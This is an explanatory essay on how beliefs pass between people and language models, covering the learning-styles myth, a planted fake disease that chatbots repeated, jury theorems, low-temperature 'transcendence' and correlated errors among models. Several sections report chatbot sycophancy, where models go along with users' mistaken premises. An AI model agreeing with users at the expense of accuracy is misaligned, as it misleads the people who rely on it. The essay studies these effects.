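# When belief loops between people and AI models correct errors and when they amplify them

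## How beliefs pass between people and models

In a belief loop, people's beliefs shape the data that an AI model learns from, and the model's answers then shape what people believe. The models discussed here are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and produce text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe how models learn human beliefs from data, return them to users in their answers, then learn the reinforced beliefs and return them again.

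Belief loops are older than AI. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, give the printing press as a precedent, since print shaped what people thought, which then shaped what was worth printing. They think that language models differ in speed and scale, and that their influence is harder to observe because most chatbot conversations are private.

A belief loop between people and AI models corrects errors if people's beliefs move closer to the truth over successive rounds, and amplifies errors if they move further from it.

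### One false belief on its way round

Many teachers believe in "learning styles", the idea that pupils learn better when teaching matches their preferred channel, such as pictures for visual learners or speech for auditory ones. Pupils do have such preferences, but researchers have repeatedly found that matching teaching to them does not improve learning. Teachers' beliefs on this question can therefore be scored against a ground truth. When Dekker, Lee and colleagues surveyed teachers in Britain and the Netherlands for *Neuromyths in Education* (2012), 93% of the British and 96% of the Dutch accepted the claim.

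People write the belief down. Newton, Najabat-Lattif and colleagues (2021), in *The Learning Styles Neuromyth Is Still Thriving in Medical Education*, collected 112 recent papers on the training of health professionals that used a learning-styles questionnaire. They judged that 102 of them (91%) would leave a reader thinking such questionnaires are useful. Only one paper tested whether matching teaching to learning styles helps, and it found no support. In many of the others, the researchers assumed that it does, gave a class the questionnaire, and then recommended changes to the teaching based on the results. Paywalls kept only ten papers out of the count, so most of this literature is open to readers and to the programs that gather web pages for training.

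A developer then trains a model on text of this sort. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the program predicts text from an enormous body of writing and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the original text. This procedure does not distinguish true sentences from false ones. The model becomes likely to continue text with a claim that many people repeat, or with its refutation if enough people write that too.

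Beliefs enter a model a second time through training on human preferences, where people compare or rate answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they liked. A rater who believes in visual learners may well prefer an answer full of charts and diagrams to one explaining that the premise is wrong. Retrieval is a third way for beliefs to enter, and it needs no training. The system searches documents when a question arrives and answers from what it finds. A search on learning styles in medical schools would mostly turn up papers like the 102.

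Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, tested three free chatbots from early 2025 (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0) on 20 myths about the brain and learning. When asked directly whether each statement was correct, the chatbots erred 26–27% of the time, compared with 40–60% for educators in most earlier surveys. The researchers then embedded the same myths in requests a teacher might really make, such as one for resources for "my visual learners". The chatbots failed to challenge the myth in 51–66% of these cases, which the researchers attributed to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. These models are now old, and the exact rates will have changed. The gap still matters because a teacher who already believes in learning styles has little reason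 to ask whether they exist.

A chatbot can move a person's stubborn belief towards the truth, at least when someone has instructed it to. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 adults who held at least one misconception about psychology. Some had a three-round conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to refute their most strongly held misconception. Others read a textbook-style passage on their misconception or chatted with the AI about something unrelated. The corrective conversation lowered belief more than the passage did, both immediately and ten days later. After two months the conversation and the passage were equally effective, and both still lowered belief more than the unrelated chat did.

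The teacher with the visual learners, by contrast, used a chatbot that nobody had told to refute anything. Moeller and Spitzer (2025) warn in *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?* that chatbots may increase belief in such myths by going along with them instead of correcting them. The worry is reasonable, but their experiment scored the chatbots' answers and did not measure any teacher's beliefs afterwards.

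Then people write again. Lesson plans, blog posts and papers go onto the web, and the next round of training collects them.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies, none of which follows the belief in learning styles through the whole loop. The case of "bixonimania" comes closer. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented this eye condition and its supposed link to screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team began posting blog entries and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it in early 2024, and that at least one preprint stated that the entire paper was made up. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called the condition "intriguing and relatively rare", and Google's Gemini said that blue light causes it. Other researchers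 then cited the preprints. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that a peer-reviewed paper had named bixonimania as an emerging condition, and that this made the models treat it as even more real.

Her account is the only evidence for that last step, which closes the loop. It is also uncertain how the hoax reached the chatbots. A few months is a short time to train and release a new model, so some of the chatbots probably found the planted pages by searching the web. A new hoax also has an advantage over the idea of learning styles, because nobody has yet written a refutation for a model to learn from.

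### The slow loop and the fast loop

The loop through training data is slow. Months or years pass between when someone writes a text and when a model trained on it is released, and any one person's contribution is tiny.

A second loop runs inside a single conversation and takes minutes. The model's internal numbers stay fixed, but each new answer depends on the context, which is the text of the conversation so far. If a user expresses a belief in a question, the model can repeat it in the reply. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) reports that models accepted more myths when "I truly believe" was put in front of them than under neutral wording. "I'm very sceptical of" generally had the opposite effect.

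Longer exchanges can shift a model's stated beliefs much further. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions about safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it had processed texts from the opposing side. Most such questions have no agreed answer, so the figures measure how easily the stated beliefs move, but not whether they move towards the truth or away from it.

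The fast loop feeds the slow one when users pick up beliefs in conversations with a model and later write them in their own words. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno emphasize this point and use it to distinguish their concern from model collapse, the loss of rare or accurate content when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. A developer can try to filter machine-written text out of a training set, but no filter will catch a belief that a teacher picked up from a chatbot and then typed out herself.

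How much passes along this route depends on how people use the answers. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "delegation" only when someone adopts an AI's recommendation in a decision that matters, with little checking or comparison. Asking for background information is not necessarily delegation. They concede that existing studies do not yet show that delegation is widespread, since most record intentions or self-reported use and few observe actual decisions.

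### Agreement is not correction

A popular model gives similar answers to many people, so their beliefs might converge. Convergence is sometimes progress, but a population can also converge on a falsehood. Qiu and colleagues give the example of geocentrism, the belief that the sun and planets circle the earth.

In a hypothetical example, five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, and they say 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16. They are off by 3.6 on average, but their errors cancel, so the group's mean is correct. All five then consult the same model and change their estimates to 14. They now agree, but each is off by 4, and averaging their estimates no longer gives the right answer.

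Disagreement can also increase as beliefs become more accurate. If the share of teachers who accept learning styles fell from 95% to 60%, teachers would disagree more, but fewer of them would be mistaken. A measure of diversity would capture the added disagreement but not the gain in accuracy. To tell whether a loop corrects errors, one has to score beliefs against the ground truth, which is hard or impossible for some questions.

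### Two expectations

On the hopeful view, a model that learns from everyone's text averages out the mistakes that differ from person to person. One author gets a date wrong and another misremembers a dose, but these errors have little effect among millions of pages. The model is then better informed than most of its users and can correct their mistakes. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) simulates people who either find things out for themselves or copy others, and treats consulting such an AI model as learning from the entire population at once, with very little effort.

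Koopman and Zuccon found that four models accepted fewer popular myths about psychology than psychology students had in an earlier survey. They tested the models on 50 myths, including one about learning styles. Under neutral wording, Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. The students had accepted 63% in their junior years and 51% in their senior years. But all 50 statements were false, so a model that tended to answer "False" would score well even if it couldn't tell myths from facts. The test by Richter and colleagues is less open to this problem because it also included true statements, and the chatbots got only 6–17% of those wrong.

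A deeper problem with using these results to defend averaging is that a model that rejects learning styles must be drawing on something other than a count of opinions. More than nine in ten of the teachers in the 2012 survey accepted the claim, so a plain average of their opinions would accept it too. Perhaps people who reject a myth are more likely to write about it. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the models' training data may have contained more refutation than support, but they could not check because most developers do not disclose it.

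The worry about belief loops starts with shared errors like that one. Many people make such an error in the same direction, so averaging their beliefs doesn't remove it, and the model returns it to them with added authority. Qiu and colleagues attribute this authority to users' tendency to treat a model as an objective third party. When users get back what they and people like them put in, they take the model's answer as independent evidence and in effect count their own opinion twice. Developers can make the same mistake if they assume that the model's earlier answers haven't influenced users' preferences.

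In experiments with 1,401 participants, Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that people who interacted with AI systems became more biased in their judgements. The effect was significantly larger than in interactions between humans, and participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them. The experiments tested perceptual, emotional and social judgements, so they provide more direct evidence for the mechanism than for its effect on factual beliefs about how children learn.

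Each camp can accept what the other describes. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, who are mostly worried, accept that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot afford a professional. Qiu and colleagues identify forces that work against convergence on falsehood, including human fact-checking and abilities that models acquire independently of people. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large the model's error is compared with the user's, how far people rely on the model's answer, and how much independent signal (evidence or judgement that the model's earlier answers did not influence) reaches them from elsewhere.

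### How the quantities combine

A few lines of arithmetic, made up for illustration, show how these counteract each other. Acemoglu (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, and Qiu and colleagues have built formal models.

Suppose that everyone shares an error of size 1. The model enlarges or shrinks it by a factor *a*, so its answer is off by *a*. People give the answer a weight of *w* and keep a weight of 1 − *w* on what they already thought, which leaves them off by 1 − *w* + *wa*. Outside evidence then removes a share *v* of whatever error remains. So:

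next error = (1 − *v*)(1 − *w* + *wa*) × present error

| Model's effect on the error (*a*) | Reliance (*w*) | Share removed by outside evidence (*v*) | Factor per round | Error after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.045 | 1.55 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.935 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 1.020 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.35 |

The first two rows differ only in the supply of outside evidence, which determines whether the error grows by half or shrinks by half. With these values of *a* and *w*, the tipping point is *v* = 0.09, where outside evidence removes about a tenth of the error each round. In the third row people rely on the model completely, and the outside evidence that was enough to shrink the error before is no longer enough. In the fourth row the model is more accurate than its users, and the error falls even without outside evidence. Heavier reliance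 would make it fall faster.

Whether reliance is harmful depends on *a*, which is not a fixed property of a model. The neuromyth figures give a very rough idea of its range. If teachers err on about 50% of the myths, the midpoint of the survey range, then the chatbots' 26–27% under direct questioning corresponds to an *a* of about 0.5. The midpoint of their results on teachers' requests, 58.5%, corresponds to about 1.2. The second estimate is less certain because failing to challenge a myth is not quite the same as asserting it. On this reading, the same chatbots would reduce the error of a teacher who asks whether learning styles are real and increase the error of one who asks for a worksheet based on them.

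The formula also treats *w* and *v* as independent, but they are probably connected. Someone who relies more on the model's answers may check less herself. For example, a researcher who can ask a chatbot may not run the test. In that case *v* falls as *w* rises, and a loop that was correcting errors can begin to amplify them even if the model doesn't change.

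## How a model can cancel the mistakes of individual authors

The hopeful view of belief loops goes back to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The theorem is about a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd-sized groups, which cannot tie), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows.

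Suppose three voters decide independently and each is right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single voter.

Most questions people ask a chatbot have more than two possible answers. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to any number of options, where the option with the most votes wins. Each voter only has to be more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. The table gives some of their calculations.

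| Chance that a voter picks the right answer | Chance of picking each wrong answer | Group right, 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 75% | 93% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 51% | 49% | 53% | 56% | 58% | 64% |
| 30% | 20%, 20%, 20%, 10% | 36% | 65% | 81% | 98% |

In the last row, about 70% of the votes are wrong, yet a group of 301 almost always picks the right answer because the wrong votes are split four ways. A group of 11 with the same abilities usually fails, so this kind of aggregation may work badly on questions that few people have written about.

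The assumptions matter, because with two options and voters who are right only 40% of the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one. Independence is also hard to achieve, since people read the same sources and learn the same concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats the idea that a huge group is infallible as untenable, and defends only the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better.

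### Averages of numbers

For a numerical estimate, such as a date or a dose, people can take the mean of the guesses instead of a vote. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, uses the name "diversity prediction theorem" for the following equation:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance between the guesses and their mean, so it measures how much people disagree. If four people guess 6, 9, 12 and 17 for a quantity whose true value is 10, their squared errors are 16, 1, 4 and 49, which average 17.5. Their mean guess is 11, and the variance is 16.5. The crowd's squared error is 17.5 − 16.5 = 1.

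Unlike Condorcet's theorem, the diversity prediction theorem assumes nothing about competence or independence. It is an algebraic identity that holds for any set of guesses, as long as the crowd's answer is the plain mean and errors are squared. The philosophy blog post *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that a weaker result holds for any strictly convex measure of error, roughly one in which each further step away from the truth adds more error than the last. Under any such measure, the mean has a smaller error, on average, than a guess picked at random.

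Under this equation, a crowd can become less accurate as its members disagree more. If the fourth person guesses 25 instead of 17, the variance rises from 16.5 to 52.5, but the average individual squared error rises more, from 17.5 to 61.5, so the crowd's squared error rises from 1 to 9. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of political arguments based on such results, points out that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in the theorem.

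Disagreement is more useful when it comes from people looking at different evidence. Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, simulated people who each predicted an outcome from a few features of a situation. Majorities were most accurate among people who worked alone and earned more for being right when others were wrong, even though these people were individually the least accurate. Majorities were less accurate when people could copy more successful predictors.

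### From a tally of authors to an answer

Pretraining pushes a language model to match the mixture of texts it learns from. If 40% of the authors who address a question give a certain answer, an ideal model gives that answer a probability of 40%. These probabilities work like a tally of votes, and the system still needs a rule for picking an answer from it.

Suppose 40% of authors answer a question correctly and the other 60% split evenly among six wrong answers, with 10% giving each one. A model that samples answers in these proportions is right 40% of the time, as often as a randomly chosen author. A model that always chooses the most common answer is right every time, even though most authors are wrong.

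Developers can move between these two rules with a setting called temperature. The usual method raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, the right answer's probability rises from 40% to 73% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 98% at 0.25. Sampling at a low temperature is therefore close to always choosing the most probable answer.

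*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines "transcendence" as a model outperforming the best of the experts whose data it learned from. A reward scores each answer, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The paper's proofs assume that all the experts answer the same range of questions, that each answer in the training data comes from an expert picked at random, and that the model has unlimited data and learns the mix of the experts' answers exactly.

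Proposition 1 states that sampling in proportion cannot beat the best expert. With *k* experts, the model's expected reward is the average of theirs, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

model's reward = (1/*k*) × (sum of the experts' rewards) ≤ best expert's reward

Sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would do so (Proposition 2). That depends on what mistakes the experts make.

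Proposition 3 covers a single expert who knows the right answers but sometimes picks at random. The random picks are spread over all the possible answers, so the right one remains the most common and the model can outperform the expert. Proposition 4 covers several experts, each of whom is always right in one field and guesses at random elsewhere. With five such experts and a question with ten possible answers, the expert in the relevant field adds 20 percentage points to the right answer, while the guesses of the other four add 8 points to every answer. The right answer ends up with 28% and each wrong one with 8%. If the test includes questions from at least two fields, a model sampled at low temperature outperforms each of the five experts.

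In both propositions, mistakes are random and no wrong answer is more popular than another. If the 60% in the earlier example had all given the same wrong answer, low-temperature sampling would have been wrong every time.

### Learning chess from weaker players

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500, taken from a database of about a billion games on the chess site Lichess. Each model learned only to predict the next character in written records of games, without being given the rules or shown the board. The researchers then rated each model on 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three different levels.

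At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Elsewhere the paper gives the first model's rating as about 1450, which is still far above any player it learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

According to the researchers, a weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder at a key moment. If players blunder in different ways, the model assigns each blunder a low probability, and low-temperature sampling avoids it. The gains were concentrated in a small number of positions, which fits this explanation. In games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's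 preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

The researchers attribute the failure of the model trained on players rated up to 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra, scattered mistakes, but the same relation doesn't hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. Presumably many players at 1500 miss the same ideas. To check this explanation, the researchers measured how much players' moves varied in the same position. Moves varied most in the data from players rated up to 1000, less in the data up to 1300 and least in the data up to 1500.

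This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. It comes from comparing only three datasets, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely recur. The measure also counts variety among good moves the same as variety among blunders.

Zhang and colleagues also gave several language models questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models scored better at lower temperatures. This supports the claim that low temperature removes noise, but not that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training data, because the test only compared temperatures.

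### Denoising, selection and generalization

Low-temperature sampling can only find answers that authors gave often enough to win the vote. Zhang and colleagues caution that they have no evidence of models devising solutions that a human expert could not. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the low-temperature route "skill denoising" and add two others, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". They tested all three on an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, which no model could have seen before. Simulated experts, each with partial knowledge, wrote the training paragraphs.

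A model can cancel individual authors' mistakes only if many authors cover the same questions and make unrelated mistakes. In one test, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and had random wrong answers for the rest. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, learned from their paragraphs and answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it instead sampled answers in proportion to their probability (a temperature of 1), its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

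Selection works even when non-experts share a misconception, provided that people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two authors, selection works only if the author who is better on a question also tends to be the more likely source of text about it. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text on their own field. A model that samples from them in proportion to how much each writes on a field is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time in both fields, while each author averages 70% across the two. The model is therefore more accurate overall than either author, even without lowering the temperature. Proposition 1 does not rule this out, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

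In the selection experiments, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, but models still approached perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and those experts wrote mainly about what they knew. This might explain how a chatbot can reject learning styles when most teachers accept them, although most of the papers that Newton and colleagues examined made learning-styles questionnaires look useful.

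A model that generalizes can give answers that no single author knew. If one author knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer won, a model that combines the two facts can name the award won by the film's writer. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model learns the general procedure for combining facts only when its training data contains enough examples to make the procedure simpler than memorizing each combination.

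Researchers gave a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) 80,000 examples that combined two facts known to the same expert. The model then correctly answered 34% of questions that required facts from two different experts, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on common answers. Phrasing the single facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. Letting it name the intermediate fact first raised the score to over 60%, but the task then becomes selecting facts, because some expert knows each step. The experts wrote nothing false, so the test did not measure how well a model combines facts when some of them are wrong.

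### Open-ended text and further training

A chess move has one standard notation, but authors can phrase the same answer in many ways, which can divide its probability among several wordings. If the 40% of authors who are right in the earlier example use five wordings equally often, and each wrong answer has only one wording, then each correct wording has a probability of 8% and each wrong one has 10%. The most probable text is then wrong, even though more authors give the right answer than any other.

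One remedy is to sample many answers and count how many share each meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had a second model reduce each answer to a short standard form. They found that base models, which have only had pretraining, were well calibrated on question-answering tasks. If about 70% of a model's answers to a question had the same meaning, that answer was right about 70% of the time. This suggests that counting by meaning works despite differences in wording, at least for questions with short answers. It is much less clear what to count when the answer is a lesson plan or an essay.

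Calibration also suggests that the 40/60 example is too optimistic. If a model is calibrated, its most common answer, with a 40% share, is right only about 40% of the time, not always. Choosing that answer is still better than sampling answers in proportion to their shares. If the truth is one of the six less popular answers whenever the most common one is wrong, sampling would be right 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22% of the time.

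The proofs in *Transcendence* assume that the model reproduces the tally exactly. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that reproduced the tally exactly would give each solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%, but smaller models did not favour it. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, none of the models in the main experiments favoured the correct solution. The models were tiny and the paper is a single-author preprint, but its results give little reason to expect pretraining to favour the truth much more than the tally does.

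Most people use models that have had further training, often on human preferences. Zhang and colleagues set this training aside, but after it a model's probabilities may no longer reflect how many authors gave each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses to requests, systematically broke calibration, as did having the model reason step by step before answering. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, gave answers that depended more on how the question was phrased than the base version's did.

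Further training can make a model's answers more accurate even as it distorts the tally of authors' opinions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning and found that accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, while calibration error rose by 13.1%. Models learn some of what this training teaches from sources other than a count of opinions, including training against a verifier. But when a developer lowers the temperature of such a model, the answer it favors may be the one raters preferred rather than the one most authors gave. Raters who share a mistaken belief could then outweigh a larger number of authors who were right.

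## Why averaging leaves shared errors in place

Averaging removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but some error usually remains however many people take part. To see how much, suppose that *N* people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error is the sum of a bias *b* that everyone shares and a personal deviation. The deviations have mean zero and variance *s*². Any two people's deviations have correlation *r*, which is 0 if one person's deviation doesn't help predict another's and 1 if everyone deviates identically.

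The group's mean is off by *b* plus the average of the *N* deviations, so its expected squared error is *b*² plus the variance of that average. To get the variance, add *s*² for each of the *N* people and *rs*² for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of different people, then divide by *N*²:

mean squared error = *b*² + [*Ns*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*rs*²] / *N*² = *b*² + *s*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*

If the deviations were independent, the last term would be *s*²/*N* and would shrink towards zero as the group grew. With a positive correlation, it never falls below *rs*². The group is only as accurate as a smaller group of independent people with the same bias, and the size of that smaller group is the effective number of independent voices:

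effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation (*r*) | 10 voices count as | 100 voices | 1,000 voices | 1,000,000 voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation *r* of 0.1, a thousand estimates count as about 10 independent ones, and so do a million, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. If the dose of a drug given on a million web pages comes from a handful of textbooks, the pages may contain little more evidence about the dose than the textbooks do. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for votes that are either right or wrong.

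Averaging more estimates does not reduce *b*, so it could not help the five people in the first section who all moved their estimates to 14.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly has the same limit. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculates that, for the tested model whose repeated ratings were most correlated, ten ratings of an item were worth 1.116 independent ratings and twenty were worth 1.123.

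### A misconception that wins the vote

In the earlier example, 40% of authors were right. If the other 60% all share one misconception, that misconception wins the vote, and relying more heavily on the vote makes the right answer less likely. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the probability of the right answer from 40% to 31%, and a temperature of 0.25 reduces it to 16%. Adding voters has a similar effect. A majority of 11 randomly chosen authors is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time.

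A misconception can be more common than the correct answer even if the mistaken authors don't all share it. If 40% of authors are right, this happens once more than two-thirds of the other 60% share the misconception, since two-thirds of 60% is 40%.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built a test for this problem, TruthfulQA, in 2021. Its premise is that a model trained to imitate human writing will also imitate popular falsehoods. According to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), each of its 817 questions has a truthful answer and a false one that reflects a common misconception. *CHORD* (2026) points out that a fluent and common answer to these questions may be the wrong one.

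Style makes the false answers more attractive, because they are short and confident while the truthful ones tend to be longer and more hedged. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* tried to separate true answers from false ones with a program trained on people's judgements of whether one statement follows from another. The program scored 0.311 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, so it usually rated the misconceptions higher. Another program scored 0.731 by using the difference in style. A model that chooses between two written answers might therefore do well by relying on style alone. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such clues, partly by requiring false answers to contain a set number of negations and hedges.

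Koopman and Zuccon's results suggest that more recent models accept fewer popular myths. TruthfulQA is now a weaker test, because its questions have been public for five years and models may have learned the answers from their training data. A model that rejects famous myths may still accept less famous mistakes, which fewer people have refuted.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how much asking a second model protects people from the first model's misconceptions. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted only the questions that both got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

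On the first leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second good model may be less useful for catching those that remain.

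Models agreed even more in a newer test. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure may overstate the agreement. If it is the share of wrong answers that went to the most common wrong option, a question that only one model got wrong would count as 100% agreement.

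A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, and the researchers infer from this that the models collectively know the answers. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for that, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

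Numerical estimates test the formula more directly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of things like the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. It grouped answers from the same model into teams of up to 30 and measured errors in powers of ten.

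A model's answers to any one question scattered independently, as averaging requires, but around a central value that was usually wrong. Across questions, errors in these central values accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the answers had scattered around the truth.

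Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59. By the formula, asking two such models gives the equivalent of 1.26 independent answers, compared with 1.05 from asking one model twice. After teams of five models saw each other's answers and revised their own over two rounds, disagreement within the teams had fallen by 93%, but the error they shared had barely changed. All the models were fairly small and answered without extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest current systems.

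Agreement is therefore a poor guarantee of correctness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to hard questions in science and mathematics. In 77% of cases on the science questions, the full version gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Agreement was still somewhat informative, because more consistent answers were more likely to be right in all twelve comparisons of models, prompts and subjects.

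Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 14 of the same questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them, or 71%, compared with an expected 38%. The result was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was 50%, compared with an expected 27%, but with only 12 shared failures the difference could have been chance.

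Shared errors also weaken the common practice of using one model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake. Adding more judges helps less when they share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges.

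### Where combining answers helped

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting "does not help" is true only in comparison with the best models. The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy, almost ten percentage points below the vote, and the vote beat 11 of them. Someone who doesn't know which model is best would therefore do better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

Voting also helps when one model's mistakes vary between attempts. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), small models averaged 48.6% accuracy across four sets of questions with a single attempt at step-by-step reasoning. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised this to 53.2%. Much of the gain came from arithmetic problems, where slips in calculation probably vary more than misconceptions do.

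A vote fails when the majority is wrong, even if a minority has the right answer. Yang and colleagues trained a model to compare competing arguments at the point where they diverged, without treating the number of supporters as evidence. When only a minority was right, the model found the correct answer 65% of the time on one set of mathematics problems and 82% on another.

Mixing different models reduces error modestly. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams drawn from each model separately. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried did significantly better than a team drawn from the single most accurate model.

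The most successful way to combine the models' forecasts used past outcomes to set each model's weight. For *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for the probability of events that people were betting on in an online prediction market. He fitted the weights on 160 earlier questions, then tested them on 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. He scored forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

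The weighted forecast scored 0.241, better than the plain average (0.313) and every individual model. Models whose errors were less correlated with the others' tended to get larger weights, whether or not they were accurate. Nine models got negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

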